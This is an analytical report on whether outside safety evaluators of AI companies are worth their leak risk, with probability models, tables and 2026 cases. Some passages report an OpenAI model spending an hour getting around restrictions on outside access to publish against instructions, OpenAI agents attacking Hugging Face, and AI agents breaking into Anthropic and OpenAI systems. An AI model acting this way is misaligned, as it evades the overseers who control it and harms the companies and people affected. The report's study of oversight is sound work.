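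None of this has been proved in court, and the authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He was out on bond by late November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former DOGE staff, broke into Anthropic through other companies' software while testing its defences under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral's researchers failed for several days, and then its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. This gave Cathedral access to meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Reuters reported that the Slack channels included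 discussions of sensitive model details.

Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but no source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day. The Russian edition of Inc. adds that Anthropic had seen no sign of anyone else using the flaws and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security.

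OpenAI has since tightened its security. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and one person told Reuters that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In November it announced that Cathedral's researchers would also test its defences. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* reproduces the announcement.

These episodes aren't enough to estimate a leak rate. Cathedral told Anthropic what it had done, which a hostile intruder would not do, and accounts from five unnamed sources don't show how many people read a document they had no reason to read. But the episodes suggest that sensitive information at AI companies, as at the agencies that employed Snowden and Teixeira, reaches people who wouldn't appear on any official list of recipients.

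### AI agents as holders of secrets

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. An agent needs access to the code to be useful to a programmer, and Plumb (2026) notes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that this access can be broad and persistent. An intruder who takes over an employee's account may also get the agent's access.

Researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, demonstrated this in July 2026. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they used a flaw in OpenAI's public discussion forum to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts. They reached the monorepo in less than 72 hours through one employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They proposed a harmless change to a document to prove they had access, then stopped. The researchers say they did not read the source code, while OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of descriptive data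 and code changes in private stores.

Agents also make a large, untidy store easier to search. Reuters reported that the monorepo was so dense that its complexity may once have put off some attackers, but an agent can sift through it. An employee or evaluator with an internal search agent can find far more than one who has to know where to look. Each recipient can therefore do more damage, even if *N*, the number of recipients, stays the same.

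An agent can leak information without help from a dishonest person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unsupervised for long periods. OpenAI gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack. The challenge's rules said to post results on GitHub. The model followed those rules, spending about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, and published its new training method.

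OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries credited the method, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing. A method for a small public challenge was probably worth little commercially, but, as expected with an algorithmic insight, people who had read the post could still use the idea after it was removed.

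OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of its longer sequences of actions, then restored limited access. In July, the company said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since. This does not establish how often agents leak, because the model's behaviour depends on its training and tasks, both of which change every few months. Lawyers are also unsure how trade-secret protection should treat agents, a question that *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Nealon, 2026) raises.

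Counting each agent separately in *N* would be misleading, because a thousand sessions of the same model share the same training. If one session ignores an instruction, many others may too. An analyst could instead treat the model as a single source of risk, with its own leak rate, that becomes more damaging as the model runs in more places. Nobody has published such a rate.

### Twenty overseers and two sizes of circle

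A worked example shows how much the number of people who already know the secret matters. Every input is an assumption. Each employee or overseer who knows the secret has a leak rate *p* of 1 in 1,000 a year and leaks independently of the others. Twenty overseers from one organisation then learn the secret. In the last column, their organisation also keeps a copy, with a 2% chance a year that someone steals or mislays it.

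| Who already knows the secret | Yearly leak risk without overseers | With 20 overseers | With 20 overseers and a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 employees | 86.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| A compartment of 30 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 6.8% |

When 2,000 employees hold the information, the overseers add about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a leak. In the compartment they add 1.9 points, or 3.8 with the copy, which more than doubles the original risk.

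Adding overseers to the large group raises the chance of at least one leak only slightly because the secret would probably leak anyway. The expected number of leaks still rises by 0.02 a year in both cases, so the overseers do the same expected harm in each if every leak goes to a different rival.

An 86.5% yearly chance of a leak may also be an overestimate for a company of this size. Based on leak rates for people with security clearances, the chance would be between 1.6% and 62%, though AI employees may leak more often than cleared people.

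### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps the same two groups and 20 overseers and changes only the leak rates. Each cell gives the yearly leak risk without overseers, then with them, then with them and a copy.

| Leak rates assumed | 2,000 employees | Compartment of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone 1 in 1,000 | 86.5%, 86.7%, 87.0% | 3.0%, 4.9%, 6.8% |
| Everyone 1 in 10,000 | 18.1%, 18.3%, 19.9% | 0.3%, 0.5%, 2.5% |
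| Employees 1 in 1,000, overseers 1 in 100 | 86.5%, 88.9%, 89.2% | 3.0%, 20.6%, 22.2% |
| Employees 1 in 1,000, overseers 1 in 10,000 | 86.5%, 86.5%, 86.8% | 3.0%, 3.2%, 5.1% |

The compartment's risk depends most on how often the overseers leak. If they leak ten times as often as employees, they raise the risk from 3.0% to 20.6%, and if they leak a tenth as often, they barely change it. There is no good evidence for either assumption.

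When people are reliable, most of the risk that overseers add comes from their organisation's copy of the information. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, the 20 overseers add 0.2 percentage points and the copy adds another 2.

The right row of the first table depends on the secret. If an outside team studies material that every engineer can open in the monorepo, the row for 2,000 employees is close. If OpenAI shows the same team work from its restricted stores, the row for the compartment fits better. As companies restrict access further, the total risk should fall, but outside overseers will account for a larger share of what remains. A company that has just cut its access list from 2,000 people to 30 therefore has a fair reason to be more careful than before about adding 20 more.

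At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 each, the same 20 overseers would shorten an expected lead of four months by about 19 hours, a lead of one year by about a week, and a lead of five years by about five and a half months.

### What several overseers can notice

Leak risk is only one side of the decision. Let *q* be the chance that one overseer organisation notices a serious problem, if there is one. If *M* organisations work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − q)^M, so the chance that at least one notices is

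1 − (1 − q)^M

The table assumes that *q* is 30%, which is a guess, since nobody appears to have measured how often evaluators catch problems at AI companies.

| Overseer organisations | Chance that at least one notices | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points |

Each further organisation adds less to the chance of catching a problem, because it makes a difference only when all the others have missed it. A second overseer still helps a lot if one overseer misses most problems, but if *q* were 80%, the second would add only 16 percentage points.

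*q* depends partly on access. At the lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors rely more heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Evaluators today are probably more likely to catch an honest mistake than something the company is trying to hide.

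### When one more overseer is worth its risk

One more overseer is worth adding if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm its leaks are likely to cause. Let *s* be the chance per year that a serious problem exists and the company's own staff miss it or fail to act on it. Let *B* be the harm an overseer prevents by noticing the problem, allowing for the chance that the company ignores the warning. Let *a* be the leak risk the overseer adds, and *D* the damage a leak would do.

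With *M* organisations already at work, the newcomer catches a problem that the rest have missed with probability s × q × (1 − q)^M. The company should add it when

s × q × (1 − q)^M × B > a × D

Suppose that *s* is 10%, *q* is 30%, each organisation sends five people with a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, and the secret belongs to a compartment of 30. The table shows how many times as harmful as the missed problem a leak would have to be (*D* divided by *B*) before the newcomer stops being worth the risk. If the value is below 1, the newcomer is not worth the risk even when the leak and the missed problem are equally harmful.

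| Organisation added | Yearly chance that only it catches a problem | Break-even, no copy | Break-even, with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0% | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 2.1% | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1.5% | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Sixth | 0.5% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Seventh | 0.4% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If a leak and a missed problem would be equally harmful, six organisations are worth having when they work only on the company's machines, but only one is when each keeps its own copy with a 2% yearly breach rate. Letting overseers take files away therefore adds a lot of risk, although the example leaves out that a copy may help them notice more.

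The better the overseers are, the fewer are worth having. If *q* were 60%, three organisations would be worth having instead of six, because those three would already catch almost everything. If *q* were 10%, eight would be worth having.

The result is more sensitive to *s*, the yearly chance of a serious hidden problem. If *s* were 1% instead of 10%, even the first organisation would be worth its risk only if the problem were at least 1.6 times as harmful as a leak. The more often a reader expects AI companies to miss serious problems, the more overseers they should want. Much of the disagreement about outside evaluators is about *s*, and the leak statistics can't resolve it.

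The calculation also assumes the leak risk ends with the year. If five overseers leave after a year but remember a method that stays valuable for three years, their added leak risk is roughly three times as large, and the first organisation's break-even value falls from 6.2 to about 2. This matters less for test results, which soon become outdated.

### Overseers who rely on the same evidence

The formula for *M* overseers assumes that each has an independent chance of noticing a problem, which isn't true if they all read the same files. If the company has left out the records that would reveal the problem, by accident or on purpose, every overseer will miss it.

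Suppose there is a 40% chance that the shared files contain a sign of the problem, and that an overseer notices the sign 75% of the time when it is there. One overseer then has a 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% chance of noticing it, as before. Adding more overseers helps much less.

| Overseer organisations | Independent evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 66% | 39.4% |
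| Any number | approaches 100% | never above 40% |

The leak risk does not shrink in the same way, because each overseer can still repeat what it has read. With the earlier inputs, and if a leak is as harmful as a missed problem, the number of organisations worth having falls from six to two. A company could make the second organisation more useful by giving it a different source of information, such as interviews with staff while the first reads records.

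In the investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research both depended on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Those transcripts were incomplete, and the missing records added a good deal to the investigation. A third organisation reading the same incomplete set might have added little.

Overseers can be alike in other ways. They may have trained at the same few companies, use the same tests, or depend on the same developers for work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. If every company picked the auditor least likely to object, *q* would be low for all of those auditors, and adding more would help little.

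OpenAI divides the work among four evaluators. Each sees different material, so a given secret reaches fewer outsiders, and together they cover more kinds of problem. But if only Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, the chance of catching that depends on Apollo alone. Having a second group look too would raise the chance, but it would also show that group the same secrets.

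### What the companies fear from rivals

The companies' worry about rivals is reasonable, since evaluators work in the same job market as the companies' staff. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that employees took confidential files to their new jobs, according to Mint. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the listed risks include people joining the company under false identities to reach its secrets and outsiders pressuring employees into sharing them. Such filings try to cover every possible risk, so the listing isn't evidence that either has happened.

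Anthropic claims in its S-1 filing that it will lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to automate the development of new models, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If that is right, leaking a training method to a competitor could cost the company far more than the value of one product. A leak to a hostile government could also harm the public, so *D* should sometimes include more than the company's lost profits.

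But the companies accept considerable leak risk for other reasons. Reuters quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Letting thousands of engineers read most of the code helps them work faster, but it exposes the code to more people than any team of evaluators would. DePue is only one former employee, and poor security inside a company doesn't justify adding more risk. Still, a company that lets 2,000 people read its material so they can work faster has a weak case for refusing 20 outside evaluators who would read the same material for safety reasons.

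The difference may be that a company gains directly from faster research, while the harm that an overseer prevents may fall mostly on other people. Suppose that a missed problem and a leak would do equal harm, but the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from the missed problem and all of it from the leak. In the earlier example, the company would then value the first overseer without a copy at 0.3% of the total harm from a missed problem. That is less than the 0.48% leak risk the overseer would add, so the company would admit nobody, while the public would want six organisations. A company can therefore estimate the leak risk honestly and still invite too few overseers.

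### What secrecy can hide

Critics reply that secrecy protects bad decisions as well as good methods. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes how two employees warned executives by email, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

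In this case people inside the company had noticed the problem, so an overseer would have helped only by making the warning harder to ignore, for example by taking it to the board or publishing it. *B* therefore has to account for warnings that are ignored. An evaluator whose contract lets it tell only the executives who ignored the employees would add leak risk with little benefit.

Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how this has worked in other industries. They accept that companies should often keep safety and security details confidential. But public reports alone can't fix the problem, because the confidential details are often the ones that matter and take expertise to interpret. The NSA's Stellar Wind programme supports their argument, since staff broke its rules while the agency's inspector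 general was not cleared to know that it existed.

This argument has limits, because most of OpenAI's secrets have nothing to do with misconduct, and sharing them with more people does not guarantee that anyone will speak up. Overseers may also trust a company more after working beside its staff for months. Access is easiest to justify for records that bear directly on safety and are of little use to a rival. To check the two employees' complaint, an overseer would have needed to know which tests ran without monitoring and who approved them, but not how OpenAI trained the models.

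## Which arrangements lower the risk from each recipient?

Sharing only safety records limits what an overseer could give away, and an owner can also control how the overseer sees those records. In the leak formulas, risk depends on the number of copies outside the owner's control, the number of people who know the secret, and each person's leak rate. Owners also try to make leakers easier to trace, hoping that people who expect to get caught will leak less.

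Most of these measures make overseers less useful, and the earlier worked example shows how much loss is acceptable. The first organisation, with five people and no copy, had a 3% yearly chance of catching a problem that the company had missed, and added about 0.5% to the leak risk. Suppose a leak and a missed problem would do equal harm. A safeguard that cut the organisation's chance of noticing a problem from 30% to below about 25% would then do more harm than good, even if it prevented every leak. Refusing to let the organisation keep a copy lowers the leak risk by about 1.9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance of noticing to about 11%. If a leak would be ten times as harmful as a missed problem, even safeguards that make the organisation much less useful can make sense, because without them the company would do better to admit nobody.

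### Fewer copies

Charnock et al. and Homewood et al. list the usual ways to let someone read a document without keeping it, including reading rooms on the company's premises, escorts, and temporary accounts that switch off automatically. Both groups expect such measures to deal with most of the risk, but they mainly cite security standards and practice in other industries, not counts of leaks with and without the measures.

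These methods work best against hackers. The hackers who broke into the OCC, the American bank regulator, could read what banks had emailed to it, but they couldn't read a document that an examiner had seen only at a bank and never quoted in an email.

These arrangements work less well against a dishonest reader. Charles Littlejohn took tax returns from the tax agency's own systems, and Edward Snowden took files from the NSA's. A reading room also protects only the copies inside it. During talks on a trade agreement between the European Union and the United States, members of the German parliament could read the draft only in a supervised room, without their phones. In May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the negotiating documents. The source of the leak is unknown, and many officials had access to the text outside that room.

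These arrangements hinder oversight mainly by limiting evaluators' time. Charnock and colleagues, who want some evaluations to last more than 20 working days, report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator whose account has expired can't repeat a test.

### Running tests without seeing the data

Evaluators can also work through an interface that runs their tests on the company's computers and returns only the results, which lets them examine some of a model's internal calculations without getting its weights. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, goes further by running an agreed program on confidential data and releasing only the agreed output. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations, and note that enclaves still need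 all parties online at the same time.

Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI model read material that is too sensitive to share with auditors, then summarise it for them. The auditors would then depend on the model to pick out what matters, which is awkward if the model comes from the company they are auditing.

Nobody appears to have published a leak rate for any of these tools, but there is some evidence about what auditors lose when their access is restricted. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could make and its computing power. At the lowest level of access, an auditor received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the scores behind the answers, then the hidden layers, which hold the model's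 intermediate calculations.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and more computing |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially the early ones |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | The first hidden layer opened to the auditor; further layers added little |

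A company could therefore refuse access to a model's internals in a fairness audit and let the auditor ask the model more questions instead. An auditor who suspects the company of faking evidence can't accept that substitute. The first two tasks used tiny models, and a different kind of auditor might do better with the same access, so the results indicate the pattern but not the amounts. Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which researchers looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

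### Fewer people, and less detail for each

A named list lets an owner see who has access, and regular reviews, like the NSA's for Stellar Wind, remove people who no longer need it. The takeover research is still the best evidence that shorter lists help. It found less suspicious trading before the announcement of bids with fewer equity partners.

Owners can also give each recipient less detail. Homewood and colleagues divide what a reviewer might see into four kinds of information:

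- Structural information shows how the company intends to govern itself, for example its organisation chart.
- Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how the company puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational information, including staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures.
- Technical information includes the code and the monitoring systems.

In the cheapest version of the proposed review, an accounting firm looks only at structural information, such as organisation charts. A rival would gain little if this leaked, but the firm would also learn little from it. For example, it couldn't tell from an organisation chart whether anyone had skipped a test.

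Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators with narrow access miss the most serious risks. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Weak monitoring can also create danger, and an evaluator who sees only the model can't check for it. Apollo has a reason to argue this because it benefits from wider access, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument.

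### A lower leak rate

Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers much as the company vets its own recruits. Vetting for security clearances seems to catch some existing problems, but nobody knows how often the people it rejects would have leaked. A company that does the vetting itself could also use it to keep out critics.

No one has measured how much penalties reduce leaks. Clearance holders and people who trade on takeover news can both go to prison, but clearance holders appear to leak less often, so the difference must have other causes as well. Brundage and colleagues want a body that could take away an auditor's accreditation, a penalty similar to losing a professional licence.

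Penalties can also silence people who should speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. If he is right, evaluators at OpenAI will hear less, even if the dismissals were justified.

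A waiting period bars a recipient from joining a rival for a set time, so that part of what they know goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend these "cooling-off periods" for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. American law makes some auditors wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a company they audited, but that rule is meant to keep audits honest, not to protect secrets.

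The benefit of a waiting period depends on how long the secret lasts. If rivals learn an insight at a constant rate, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that it is still secret when the period ends is e^(−w/T), where *w* is the length of the period and *T* is the expected lead.

| Expected lead | Still secret after 6 months | Still secret after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 22% | 5% |
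| 1 year | 61% | 37% |
| 5 years | 90% | 82% |

A one-year wait between jobs would make most short-lived insights worthless to the new employer but would do little to protect the few that last. It would have helped in the KPMG case, because the inspection list that Brian Sweet brought with him in 2015 covered only that year. It would not have stopped the later leaks, because Jeffrey Wada, who leaked those lists, was still at the regulator.

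Restrictions on changing jobs reduce the number of moves. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in 2009 that inventors in Michigan changed employers about 8% less often, compared with inventors in similar states, after a 1985 legal change let companies enforce such restrictions. The study didn't measure leaks, and people who stay in their jobs can still leak information. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people taking a job, so a waiting period there might be hard to impose on an individual evaluator. A waiting period would also make evaluation a less attractive career in a field that already lacks qualified people.

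### Easier tracing

Access logs record who opened, copied or printed a file. In 2017 *The Intercept* showed the US government a copy of a secret NSA report while checking that it was genuine. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the publication from her work computer. The FBI arrested her within days.

Logs can also change behaviour if someone acts on them quickly. Culbertson, Jiang and Bai reported a trial in 2022 at an American hospital whose software spotted employees looking at patient records without a reason. Of those who received a warning email, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of those who received none. People mostly look up a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity, so a spy might respond differently. Still, the trial suggests that logs deter people who know someone reads them. Google's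 systems recorded Linwei Ding's uploads, but he continued for a year.

Owners can also mark each copy differently so they can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by varying the spacing between sentences in each employee's copy of an email. The method fails if the leaker or publisher removes the marks. Greenpeace Netherlands said that the trade documents it received contained features that could identify the source, so it retyped them before publication.

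Logs of which files an evaluator opens show an AI company what the evaluator is investigating. The company could use them to prepare its answers in advance, much as KPMG did with the leaked inspection lists. To reduce this risk, the company's security staff could hold the logs and keep them from the teams under review.

### The JASON proposal to ration access by risk

Most of these safeguards still leave a yes-or-no decision about who gets access. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, proposed replacing that decision with a budget for risk. JASON objected that a clearance treats the risk from a cleared person as zero and the risk from anyone else as unacceptable, although both are somewhere in between. The clearance system also doesn't account for the harm done when someone who needs information doesn't get it.

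Under their plan, officials would measure the risk of each kind of access, decide how much total risk to accept, and share information until they reached that total. They would measure risk in tokens. One token might represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. A printed copy would require more tokens because people can carry it elsewhere, and so would a more sensitive document or a less reliable reader. Each organisation would receive a fixed number of tokens and use them for the access it needed most.

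Suppose an AI company gives an evaluation team 1,000 access tokens a month. Opening a record of which tests ran without monitoring uses 2 tokens, and opening a file that explains a new training method uses 200. The team could read hundreds of safety records, or open the training file when a particular suspicion justified it. Someone who tried to download everything, which Jack Teixeira was in effect able to do, would soon run out of tokens.

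The budget's weak point is the risk score assigned to each file. Even the leak rate for cleared people is uncertain by a factor of 60. If all the scores were wrong by the same factor, the budget would still steer people towards the less risky files, but nobody would know how much risk they had accepted in total. An algorithmic insight is also hard to score, because a person can learn it in one reading. A company that set the scores could limit access to embarrassing records by scoring them as high-risk.

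Defense Department researchers worked on related schemes that would weigh need against risk for each request, but the government still relies on clearances. There appears to be no published test of whether a token system reduces leaks.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack was a small test of on-site access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

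No leak from the visits is publicly known. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because three people who each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking per year would together have only a 0.3% chance of a leak in a year.

The harm to the investigation is easier to see. If it had ended after the planned two days, it would have missed the fuller transcripts, which arrived only on the last visit. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, said that OpenAI's redactions were the only important removals, and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry had influenced what they chose to write and redact.

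This caution arises because the company can decide whether to invite the evaluators again, not because secrets need protecting. Reading rooms and access logs would not remove it. A legal right of access would help more.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. As further safeguards, the companies were discussing having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

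Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

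More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the evaluators' open letter. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they also argued evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, seems to fail that condition. METR made its own proposals on 14 October, including private interviews with staff.

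Private interviews and company observers are hard to combine. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems that they have not told senior managers. Few would do so with a company observer in the room, so requiring one could deprive an overseer of a good source of information. The protection would be modest, because an observer might stop an evaluator from photographing a screen but can't stop them from remembering what was on it.

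The bar on working at two companies would stop one person from carrying know-how directly between them, which is the worry when rivals share an auditor. It would also prevent the most experienced evaluators from comparing the companies' practices. A bar on whole organisations did not last, since METR signed with OpenAI in November while also working at Anthropic. METR could still give each company a separate team, though the teams would share managers.

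Redacting a report keeps secrets out of the published version, and readers lose less information when the redacted categories are narrower. But controlling publication does not prevent the leak the companies said they feared, in which an evaluator takes a training method to a rival, because the evaluator has already read the method.

The agreements that followed differ most in this respect. In the table, Anthropic's terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and from Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

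| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Most internal information | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
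| Approval to publish | Not needed | Needed | Not needed for conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Anthropic approves the whole report | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right protects oversight without revealing any secrets, because it lets readers judge how much the missing information matters.

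Anthropic limits the detail it gives even its most trusted evaluator, METR, by banning the sharing of model architecture. The ban protects a commercial secret that METR may seldom need, though METR would need it if a safety problem came from the design itself. OpenAI's limits are tighter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that evaluators organise their work around testing a developer's specific safety claims. This focus need not restrict the evidence evaluators see, but in December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

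Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak from six people during the four-month pilot would be about 0.2%. Narrow access reduces the damage such a leak could do, but OpenAI would have taken that risk even if Apollo finished without an answer.
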